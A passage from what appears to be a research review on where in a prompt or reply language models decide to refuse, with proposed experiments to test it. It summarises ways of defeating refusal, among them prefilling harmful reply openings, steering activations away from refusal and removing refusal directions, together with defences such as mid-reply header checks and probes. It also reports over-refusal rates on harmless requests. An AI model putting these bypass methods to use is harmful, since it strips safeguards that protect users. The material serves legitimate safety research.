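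A second set, the continuation neurons, illustrates this problem. These neurons were active when the model was told to keep going, but not when it was told to stop at harmful content. Strengthening them led to more harmful replies to unfinished questions. On XSTest, it made the model refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests, so the neurons seem to suppress refusal in general, not just prolong a sentence.

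Sample outputs in the workshop version raise further doubts about the labels. Raising the factor from 0.25 to 4 for the neurons linked to continuing lengthened a Qwen model's sentence from 25 to 66 characters. Doing the same for the neurons linked to stopping also lengthened it, from 25 to 69. These are single examples, but they suggest that neurons selected in this way don't reliably control when a sentence ends.

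## Is refusal decided once, or checked again during the reply?

A model that writes a compliant sentence and then refuses can't have settled the matter before its first word. In 2024, however, the evidence suggested that safety training acts mostly on the first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from another model, and measured at every position $k$ of the answer how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

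$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. The difference between the chat model and the base model was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

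Training can take this shortcut because the probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Lowering the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the whole answer 500 times less likely, even if the second stays the same. Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example replies don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. A model trained on rewards for its own replies soon stops producing harmful openings, so it rarely loses reward for what would follow them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also argues mathematically that training mostly changes predictions early in a reply. Text that has begun one way tends to continue that way, so later predictions respond only weakly to small changes in the model's weights.

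Starting a reply with a refusal phrase can prevent many harmful replies, even in a model with no safety training. When Qi and colleagues made the base version of Llama 2, which had no such training, start its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. The model must have continued the refusal because that is how such texts usually go on.

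Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training examples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turned into a refusal. The table shows how often the model completed a harmful reply that someone else had begun.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
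| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Shallowness therefore comes from training, and newer methods reduce it in different ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between reply positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, the trained model's difference from the base model stays high throughout the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to respond. Its difference from the base model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the model still decides at one point, but later and after more processing.

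### Inserting the template in the middle of a reply

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tried to trigger refusals partway through a harmful reply without retraining the model. They inserted the assistant header, the template tokens that normally introduce a reply, into the middle of the reply. In the sixteen-token example, this would mean repeating the closing template tokens after, say, the hundredth token. The model then writes up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and lets the original reply continue.

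The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, then used the openings of those answers, from dozens of tokens to 2,500, as the start of another model's reply. They tested models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. When the reply began with 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent in several models. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25 per cent after 100 tokens. With the header inserted, its refusal rate was more than 95 per cent, even after 500 tokens.

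The table compares several methods on Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens. The last column gives refusals of harmless XSTest requests in normal use.

| Method | AdvBench requests refused | HEx-PHI requests refused | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on interrupted harmful replies | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
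| Inserting the header and letting the model write | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Inserting the header and reading it with a probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

The second row uses the training method of Qi and colleagues, which covered only about the first hundred tokens of a reply but still had some effect at 500 tokens. The last column understates the two header methods' total over-refusal. Gemma already refuses 14 per cent of the XSTest requests without any check, so the figures of 6.2 and 0.4 per cent probably count only refusals that the checks caused. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, letting the model write after the header caused refusals in at most 0.6 per cent of cases, and the probe caused them in at most 1.8 per cent.

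Repeated checks can still become costly in long replies. If each check wrongly stops a harmless reply with probability $\varepsilon$, and the errors are independent, $n$ checks stop it with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An error rate of only 0.1 per cent per check would stop 9.5 per cent of harmless replies after 100 checks.

Zhang and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on about 600,000 hidden states, taken every 25 tokens along harmful and harmless replies. It classified more than 99.5 per cent of new states correctly at the inserted header, but did consistently worse at the last token of the reply's own text. At the header, harmful and harmless replies also became easier to separate as they grew longer, so the model can use the harmful text it has written since the request, not just its first assessment of the request.

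The accuracy may be somewhat inflated because the harmful training replies came from a jailbroken GPT model and the harmless ones from other sources, so a probe could learn to recognise the writer as well as the harm. But the probe also worked on text that Gemma itself wrote under attack, which style alone is unlikely to explain. There it cut the average success rate of four attacks from more than 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

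In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies, but the header was less effective at making the model refuse. A probe can therefore detect harm at the header even when the model does not refuse.

### What the moved header proves

The behavioural result is stronger evidence than the probe because the researchers changed something and refusal changed with it. It also separates the closing template from the end of the user's request, which always occur together in an ordinary chat. When the template tokens appear 500 tokens later, refusal returns there. A model can therefore reverse a decision made before its first word when these tokens appear again. This supports Leong and colleagues' emphasis on the template, though the header could still be relaying a signal from the harmful text before it.

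But besides providing a place to store a judgement, the header interrupts the harmful text and starts a new reply, where training has made refusals most likely. A different interruption might work just as well. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since a hidden state from harmless prompts restored refusal as completely as one from harmful prompts.

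The low refusal rates for harmless requests don't rule this out. After any interruption, a model might return to the reply it would normally give, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it isn't. The necessary control is to measure refusal after inserting other tokens at the same point, such as a line break, a full stop, the header for the user's turn, or the assistant header with a different role word. If a line break restored refusal as often as the unmodified assistant header, the interruption would be the likely cause.

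Zhang and colleagues inserted different tokens and measured how well a probe could detect harm with each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word "assistant" gave one of the clearest signals, and header tokens did much better than a newline. This shows that the header makes harm easier to detect, but we would need refusal rates for the same tokens to show that it also restores refusal better.

### Inside a reply that someone else has begun

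In the main experiments of *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Qwen2.5 1.5B normally refused all the harmful requests, but it refused only 3 per cent when its reply began with a supplied opening that agreed to help. The model's harm signal at the end of the prompt was the same in both cases, because one-way attention prevents later text from affecting earlier positions.

The harm signal still had some influence. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the refused requests tended to have a stronger harm signal. The probe's scores separated the two groups with an accuracy measure of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, where 0.5 is chance. The harm signal and the opening therefore seem to compete to influence whether the model refuses, much as refusing competes with finishing a sentence.

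To find out where in the reply this competition takes place, the study added the harmfulness direction back at different positions. It counted the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens as the reply:

| Where the direction was added | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| First token only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole reply | 41% |

A more complete description of the refusing state worked better. The study averaged the difference between the model's states when it refused and when it complied, and added it over the first half. Refusal on new requests rose from almost zero to 74 per cent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So this result, unlike the one with whole replaced states, doesn't come from disruption alone.

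The "second half" starts only about eight tokens after the supplied opening, so the experiment shows only that the first few tokens matter more than the next few. It can't show whether a model reconsiders at the end of a long sentence or after several paragraphs.

The study also blocked attention from the first nine generated tokens to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when it blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect. In the base version, which has no safety training, the early block reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while the control block left it unchanged. The opening therefore works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, not by switching off a safety mechanism. Safety training determines what happens when this tendency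 weakens. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, refusal returned only when the model was steered at every step of the reply, which also suggests that refusal needs support over several tokens. The steering affected malicious requests 16 times as strongly as benign ones, so it didn't just make the model refuse everything.

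*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar delay on unsafe medical requests when the model wrote its own opening. The study put the model's internal "thoughts" into words as it read each request and wrote its reply. Safety concerns appeared during reading whether the model later refused or complied. Refusal language appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14 refused cases, but during writing in all 14. It appeared in none of the 6 answers that complied. With 20 requests, the exact proportions are uncertain, but the difference between refusals and compliant answers during writing is unlikely to be due to chance.

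### Where reasoning models make up their minds

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, which gives it many more opportunities to switch between refusing and complying. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the trace affects the outcome. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and generated five traces per request and five answers per trace. If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, answers from different traces would vary no more than answers from the same trace. In all four models, compliance was considerably more consistent among answers from the same trace than among answers from different traces. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a trace averaged 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

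To see when the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues took traces for 32 requests per model, cut them after each sentence, and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually, which fits its training to reason about safety policies, whereas the distilled model mainly learned to imitate another model's traces. The researchers chose these requests because different traces had led to different outcomes, so the results don't show how often that happens in general.

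The written trace can also preserve a decision when the hidden states change. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the same distilled Llama model away from refusal. Steering reversed 39 per cent of refusals when the original trace stayed in place, 70 per cent when the trace was removed, and 94 per cent when the model rewrote its trace under steering. After the steering ended, the new trace alone kept 48 per cent of this last effect. The model evidently uses the conclusion already written in the trace, so it doesn't have to compute the decision again for later tokens.

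In GPT-OSS-20B, no single place in the prompt or reasoning trace gave a direction whose removal stopped most refusals and kept the text coherent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that removing a direction taken at the end of the prompt reversed 4 per cent of refusals, and removing one taken at the last reasoning token reversed none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole trace eliminated 88 per cent, but only by making the text incoherent.

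Two studies disagree about where the refusal signal drops in models that reason but then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, the signal rose and levelled off during the reasoning, then dropped at the closing tokens. Models with better safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent, so the drop depends on what the model has already written as well as on the closing tokens.

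Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, instead found a sharp drop at the first reasoning token in some of the same models. The earlier study used a probe on the last layer and stretched every trace to a common length, which could hide a dip at one token. Yang and colleagues averaged over all layers and compared each reasoning model with an ordinary chat model from the same family. At that token the chat model is starting its answer, often with a refusal, while the reasoning model usually writes a word such as "Okay", so part of the gap may come from the difference in wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found this problem with a similar measure, which a harmless forced opening lowered even more than the attack did.

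The better evidence for the first token comes from an intervention. Yang and colleagues trained a single artificial token to make the model respond safely, and placed it either before the user's prompt or at the start of the reasoning. They trained it separately for each position, with the same data and settings. The table gives the share of StrongREJECT's harmful requests that led to unsafe replies:

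| Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | No added token | Token before the prompt | Token at the start of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 37.3% | 41.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 49.2% | 64.9% | 4.8% |

Position clearly matters here. But a token before the prompt can't carry information about the request, because each token can attend only to earlier ones, while a token at the start of the reasoning can draw on the whole request. The experiment also shows where an added token works best, which may not be where the unmodified model decides whether to refuse. Placing the token later in the reasoning would show whether it has to be at the start or works anywhere after the request. The token also raised errors on XSTest from 5.2 to 11.6 per cent in the Llama model and from 13.2 to 37.2 per cent in the Qwen model.

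### When the first word isn't written first

In all these models, the first token of a reply is also the first one the model generates, so its influence could come from its position in the text or from being generated first. Diffusion language models separate the two because they start with a row of masked positions and fill some of them in at each denoising step, in any order. Each prediction can draw on the whole row, including tokens further to the right.

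Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. When the models refused, the typical refusal words appeared within the first 8 per cent of steps and mostly near the start of the reply. To vary position alone, the researchers put a fixed phrase of refusal or agreement at different places in an otherwise empty 128-token reply, before the first step. The table shows the share of unsafe replies:

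| Model and inserted phrase | No phrase | At token 1 | At token 32 | At token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA chat, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream chat, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |

A phrase fixed before the first step affected safety even far into the reply. The effect was strongest at the start in every case, and in Dream it was small by token 96. Wang and colleagues conclude that both the step and the position matter.

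A simpler explanation for part of the position effect may be that the inserted phrase of agreement mainly influences the text after it, and little room is left for that text at token 96. In one of the paper's examples, the chat model refuses at the start of the reply and then writes harmful text after the phrase. Scoring the text before and after the phrase separately would test this explanation.

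Wang and colleagues varied the denoising step at which they fixed a refusal word in place, doing so only if the word was already the model's top prediction at some masked position. In the base models, fixing the word at the earliest steps made replies safer, but the benefit had mostly faded after step 8. The word's position wasn't held constant, though. More of the early positions are filled as denoising goes on, so a word added later may also land further into the reply. The experiment is evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of position.

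Their most direct evidence on whether refusal is settled once comes from replies they did not alter. In LLaDA's chat version, refusal words were the top prediction at some early position in 98 per cent of unsafe replies and in all safe ones. But the model wrote such a word in only 4.1 per cent of the unsafe replies, compared with 98 per cent of the safe ones. The signal lasted an average of 7 steps in the unsafe replies and 21 in the safe ones. When the researchers made the models write refusal words whose signal had stayed strong for three steps, the share of unsafe replies on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 28.8 to 23.3 per cent in LLaDA and from 10.0 to 5.3 per cent in Dream. Most of LLaDA's unsafe replies remained, so keeping an early refusal signal prevents only some of these failures.

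## Which experiments would show that a position triggers refusal?

Much of the evidence so far fits several answers, because in short prompts the harmful word, the end of the sentence and the closing template are only a few tokens apart. A decisive test needs prompts for which the answers imply different results. The table gives predictions for four changes. "Strongest position" means the position where copying a hidden state between prompts changes refusal most.

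| If refusal depends on | Final mark removed | Neutral words put between the harmful word and the sentence end | Harmless sentence added after the request | Assistant header repeated later, inside the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the token after the harmful word | no change | strongest position stays beside the harmful word | strongest position stays beside the harmful word | refusal returns no more often than after other interruptions |
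| the sentence boundary | refusals fall | strongest position moves with the mark | strongest position stays at the first sentence's mark | a full stop works as well as the header |
| the closing template | no change | strongest position stays in the template | strongest position stays in the template | the header works better than any other interruption |
| the start of the reply | no change | strongest position is among the first reply tokens | strongest position is among the first reply tokens | anything that starts a new reply works |
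| no single place | small fall at most | effect spreads over several positions | effect spreads over several positions | several interruptions work partly |

All four changes require counting refusals, and the middle two also require patching. Removing the final mark is the easiest test but also the weakest, because the template's end-of-turn marker comes straight after it and may serve as a boundary itself. An unchanged refusal rate therefore wouldn't rule out the sentence boundary as the trigger. Removing a mark from the middle of the prompt avoids this problem.

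### Keeping the words and moving the positions

A factorial design tests every combination of several changes, so that researchers can separate their effects. The invented request below varies where a neutral phrase ("in a busy city") and a neutral sentence stand:

| Neutral phrase | Neutral sentence | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| before the harmful word | first | I live near the coast. How does somebody in a busy city steal a car? |
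| after the harmful word | first | I live near the coast. How does somebody steal a car in a busy city? |
| before the harmful word | last | How does somebody in a busy city steal a car? I live near the coast. |
| after the harmful word | last | How does somebody steal a car in a busy city? I live near the coast. |

Each of the four versions appears with and without the question mark, and with either "steal" or the harmless "wash", which makes sixteen prompts per request. All four rows contain the same words, so a difference between them can't come from vocabulary or length. Deleting a mark between two sentences also makes the text harder to read, so a further control deletes the full stop after "coast" instead. This does similar damage to the grammar but leaves the boundary of the harmful sentence intact.

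Moving text is a safer way to test position than adding text, because even neutral text can affect refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a blank image with neutral filler text of the same length in tokens in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested some models with reasoning both on and off. The image clearly changed refusal in 15 of the model settings. The filler didn't reproduce the change in 11 of those, but in the other four its effect was about as large as the image's or larger.

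The choice of harmless prompts matters just as much. When Foo and Lee replaced their template-made harmless prompts with natural ones, the effect of removing the harmful–harmless contrast at layer 16 fell from 7.10 to 1.79. To build better pairs, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) puts harmful and harmless actions of equal length into the same hand-written sentences, then checks whether a probe can separate the two groups from surface features alone. That probe scored 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5, while a probe on one of the model's internal quantities scored 0.95.

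### Choosing requests and judging replies

The test should use requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, since a refusal rate near 0 or 100 per cent leaves no room for a change. A pilot run can find these requests, but the main test then needs fresh samples, because some requests will look borderline in the pilot only by chance. Their refusal rates will move on a second run even if the prompt stays the same.

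Borderline requests are also the least stable. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests and sampled five responses to each request at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how randomly the software picks the next token, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests changed label between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Between 5 and 12 per cent changed even at temperature 0, partly because of tiny numerical differences between runs and partly because the judge labelled responses inconsistently.

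In Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single sample agreed with the majority label 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. One sample per prompt is therefore adequate at temperature 0, but higher temperatures need several. Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, with 89 per cent falling below the study's stability threshold. A test set chosen only for instability would consist largely of copyright requests, so researchers should balance the categories of harm.

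The experiments also need someone to judge the full replies, because a reply's opening doesn't always show whether the model refused. Kumar and Ahuja found that in 10 per cent of their Llama pairs, the refused request and its successfully rewritten version led to replies with the same first word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used a list of typical refusal openings, which missed 715 of 8,512 refusals. In 31 of the 8,512, the model began as if it were complying and declined later. These late refusals matter most for studying sentence boundaries in the reply, so the judge should record where each refusal begins.

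Sampling at high temperature makes first tokens even less reliable as a sign of refusal. For harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B refused at temperature 0, 76 per cent of sampled refusals began with a standard opening at temperature 1, and 51 per cent did at temperature 2. A drop in responses that begin with "I'm sorry" could therefore reflect a change of wording rather than fewer refusals.

### One comparison with numbers

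Suppose researchers give a model 400 different harmful requests, each with and without its question mark, and label every reply:

| | Refused without the mark | Answered without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the mark | 210 | 30 |
| Answered with the mark | 10 | 150 |

Removing the mark lowers refusals from 240 to 220, or from 60 to 55 per cent. McNemar's test asks whether a net change of this size could be chance. It ignores the 360 requests whose outcome stayed the same and compares the 30 that lost their refusal with the 10 that gained one:

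$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_{\text{lost}}-n_{\text{gained}})^2}{n_{\text{lost}}+n_{\text{gained}}}=\frac{(30-10)^2}{40}=10$$

If the mark made no difference, random changes would go in both directions about equally often, and a result at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.002. The test can therefore find an effect even in an unstable model. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give a probability of about 0.15, because the large differences between requests would hide the small effect of the mark.

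Small samples remain a problem. In the model Kimi-VL, Zhang and colleagues saw refusals fall from 26 to 17 out of 100 after an intervention, but they didn't count the result because an exact McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.078. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Sixteen versions of each of 25 requests make 400 prompts that aren't independent, so an analysis of the full design has to keep all versions of a request together.

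The harmless twins then show what kind of change the mark caused. Zhang and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory. With $H$ as the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ as the share of harmless ones refused, and $z$ as the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ is the threshold for refusing, which is higher when the model refuses less. The same fall from 60 to 55 per cent can mean two different things:

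| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Separation $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mark | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Without it, if both rates fall | 55% | 15% | 1.16 | 0.46 |
| Without it, if only the first falls | 55% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.36 |

If refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests both fall, the model has become less likely to refuse requests in general. If only refusals of harmful requests fall, it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart, which is closer to the popular claim about guardrails. The first result is quite likely when a change adds no content. In all 14 model settings where the blank image clearly affected both refusal rates, the rates moved in the same direction.

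### Patching in both directions

A behavioural effect shows that the mark matters, but not that the model stores a refusal signal there. To look for a stored signal, researchers would patch activations between the twins in both directions, one layer at a time, at every position from the harmful word onwards. This would test whether each position is sufficient for refusal and whether it is necessary. Because several positions may carry the same signal, they should also patch groups of positions, such as the mark together with the template.

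The layer where the effect is largest may depend on the position. Hu and colleagues found that the effect moved to deeper layers as the distance from the harmful word grew, so a comparison at one fixed layer could favour one position. Using the best layer for each position avoids this, but the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. Researchers could choose each position's layer using half of the requests and measure the effects on the other half.

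The choice of controls can also affect an experiment's conclusion. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested 24 random directions. Adding one during an attack restored refusal in 14 per cent of cases on average, but the rate ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across directions. Using a single random direction as the control could therefore make a real effect look like noise, or noise look like a real effect. Random directions can also be too weak a comparison. Foo and Lee found that removing them changed the refusal score by at most 0.02, while removing directions that separated two sets of harmless prompts changed it by 0.47 on average and by as much as 1.89. Directions of the second kind are a stricter control because they reflect real differences between prompts.

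### Blocking attention from a position

Patching replaces what a position contains. Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, leaves the contents alone and stops other positions from reading them. *Back to the Question* (2026) describes the usual method, which adds a term $M$ to the attention scores:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right), \qquad M_{q,k}=-\infty \text{ for each blocked pair}$$

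The first term measures how well each reading position $q$ matches each position $k$ that it could read from. Setting an entry of $M$ to minus infinity reduces the corresponding attention weight to zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens and the researcher blocks the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The head then reads more from those two tokens, which could by itself change whether the model refuses.

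Zhang and colleagues used this method to test how a blank image affects refusal. In most of their models, the image came after the request, so one-way attention prevented it from changing the states of the request tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image raised refusals of harmless requests from 46 to 82 out of 100. When the researchers stopped all later positions from attending to the image, refusals fell to 55. The block mostly reversed the image's effect. With it, the model answered 27 of the 37 requests that it had refused only with the image, but just 3 of the 45 that it had refused both with and without the image. Blocking attention to the image in only the last nine of the 36 layers had no clear effect, so the relevant information from the image had already reached later positions by then.

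Refusals remained 9 points above their original level, although the image could no longer influence the reply. In another model, MiMo-VL, the image lowered refusals of harmless requests from 42.6 to 19.9 per cent, and the block raised them to 52.7 per cent. The remaining differences from the original refusal rates must come either from the block itself or from the image tokens, which still shift the template to later positions. The study has no control that separates these explanations.

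To test the question mark, researchers would stop all later tokens from attending to it, then compare the result with stopping them from attending to "city", the word next to it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which traces how a model reads a list of options, uses this type of control and blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. A second block would stop the question mark from attending to "steal". If both blocks reduce refusal more than their controls do, information about the harm probably reaches the reply through the question mark.

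### Does the template combine signals or copy a result?

Blocking alone can't show whether the template makes the decision or relays it. Requests whose harm depends on a combination of words could help:

| | bomb | shed |
|---|---|---|
| **build** | How do I build a bomb? | How do I build a shed? |
| **report** | How do I report a bomb? | How do I report a shed? |

Only one of the four is harmful. With $h$ as the hidden state at a given position and layer, the part that belongs to the combination is

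$$I=(h_{\text{build, bomb}}-h_{\text{report, bomb}})-(h_{\text{build, shed}}-h_{\text{report, shed}})$$

If the state contains only separate signals for "build" and "bomb", they cancel and $I$ is zero. A non-zero $I$ shows that the model has combined the words, though it may represent something other than harm. To test whether $I$ causes refusal, researchers can add it to the question mark's state in the prompt about building a shed, in a layer before the template positions read from that state. If the model then refuses, but doesn't when they add the same kind of term calculated from harmless words, the request tokens can supply a combined signal and the template need only pass it on. If $I$ causes refusal only when added at template positions, the model more likely combines the words there.

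### An existing study to build on

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, applied patching at chosen positions to a simpler question. They gave three Llama models short facts followed by an instruction, for example two labelled fields and a request for the value of one. A second prompt differed only in the keyword, so that it asked for the other field. They then copied the keyword's hidden states from one prompt into the other, layer by layer, and measured how often the answer changed:

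$$\text{flip rate}_\ell=\frac{\text{answers that switch after patching layer } \ell}{\text{all prompts tested}}$$

The flip rate was high in the early layers, then dropped close to zero. Pola and Balasubramanian call the layer where this drop occurs the "instruction onset" and interpret it as the point where the model switches from reading the instruction to carrying it out. The measurement supports only the narrower conclusion that later layers no longer need the keyword's own position. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the last prompt token had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect after it, so the information had moved towards the end of the prompt. Two-step tasks had their onset at about the same layer.

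A refusal version of this experiment could treat "steal" as the keyword and measure the same curve at the next token, the question mark and each template token. If the effect disappeared from "steal" at layer 10, appeared at the question mark in the same layers and reached the template at layer 14, the signal probably passed through the question mark. If the effect moved directly from "steal" to the template, that would be evidence against the sentence boundary playing a role.

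The original study's control patched tokens from the facts and found no effect at any layer. This result was certain in advance, because the facts came before the instruction and, with one-way attention, their states are identical in both prompts. A refusal study should use control tokens that come after the harmful word. It should also test the tokens between the keyword and the end of the prompt, which the original study left out, because the information might be there before it reaches the end.

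The third change concerns how to find the onset. The study fits a step to the curve by choosing the split $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_{\ell\le s}(f_\ell-\bar f_{\text{before}})^2+\sum_{\ell>s}(f_\ell-\bar f_{\text{after}})^2$$

where $f_\ell$ is the flip rate at layer $\ell$ and each $\bar f$ is the average on its side of the split. This calculation returns a layer even when there is no step. For a flip rate that falls steadily from 1 to 0, it puts the onset in the middle. The published curves do show a clear drop, but refusal might fade more gradually, so researchers should report the whole curve.

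### What cheaper measurements leave open

Probes and word predictions from intermediate layers are much faster than these interventions and can suggest where to look. But a probe that works well at one position may be reading a result that the model computed elsewhere. For example, in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a probe in the closing template caught 43.9 per cent of harmful prompts, 7.4 percentage points more than the models' own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. The paper attributes the gain to a better reading of the models' decision, not to a separate judgement of harm. The logit lens, which converts each layer's state into a word prediction, has a similar limit, because the refusal may be determined before "sorry" becomes the top prediction.

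First-token scores measure the effect of an intervention, but they may not predict the full reply. Foo and Lee lowered the refusal score by roughly similar amounts in four models. In separate tests of full replies, removing the direction turned 75 per cent of refusals into harmful answers in one model, 49 and 10 per cent in two others, and none in the fourth. In the first model, the score matched the judges' verdicts on 97 per cent of replies when it was far from zero, but on only 70 per cent of the replies written after the intervention, when it was close to zero. Many interventions meant to switch a model between refusing and answering will produce scores in this less reliable range near zero.

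### Does the position move with training?

A position might matter because of how the network works in general, or because safety training happened to use a certain format. To separate these explanations, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on the same requests and replies and vary only the format:

| Copy | Format of the training requests |
|---|---|
| A | every request ends with a mark |
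| B | no request ends with a mark |
| C | half of the requests end with a mark, chosen at random |
| D | as in C, with neutral tokens between the request and the template |

Harmful and harmless requests need the same mix of endings within each copy. Otherwise the mark would predict refusal, and the model could learn it as a cue, just as Kim and Kim's models learned single words. The researchers would then test every copy on prompts with and without marks and repeat the patching.

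If the mark matters in copy A but not in B or C, its role comes from the training format. Copy A might refuse less without the mark only because it never saw unmarked requests in training, so a lower refusal rate isn't enough to show this, and the patching results have to change too. If the strongest position is the same in all four copies, its role more likely comes from the architecture or from the earlier training on ordinary text. Copy D tests whether the signal gathers at the template tokens or at whatever comes right after the request.

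The experiment should train several copies of the model with each format. Nguyen and colleagues found that two runs of the same training can produce slightly different models, so a difference between one copy from each format could be due to chance. The base model should go through the same tests, as in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*.

### Results that would refute each answer

The sentence boundary would be in serious trouble if removing the mark after the harmful sentence changed refusal no more than removing the one after the harmless sentence, and if blocking attention to the mark did no more than blocking the word beside it. The test would have to be large enough to make a null result meaningful. If 10 per cent of requests change their outcome for any reason, the margin of error on the net change with $n$ requests is about

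$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{n}}$$

With 400 requests, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so a null result would not rule out a small effect. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 960 requests.

The claim that the token after the harmful word triggers refusal would be undermined if that token's effect disappeared when neutral words followed it, while the effect at the end of the sentence remained. The peak that Hu and colleagues measured would then be a result of using short prompts. If the token's effect remained but replacing its state in harmful prompts never prevented refusal, the position would be sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and so a trigger only in that weaker sense.

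If adding the combined signal from "build" and "bomb" to the request's own tokens caused refusal, there would be no grounds to say that the decision is made at the closing template, though the template could still be a necessary relay. If a line break inside a harmful reply restored refusals as often as the assistant header does, the template tokens would have no special role in restarting refusal.

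Researchers could make a change at one prompt position, then start the replies to the changed and unchanged versions with the same twenty neutral tokens. If the change still affects how often the model refuses afterwards, the start of the reply can't be the whole explanation.

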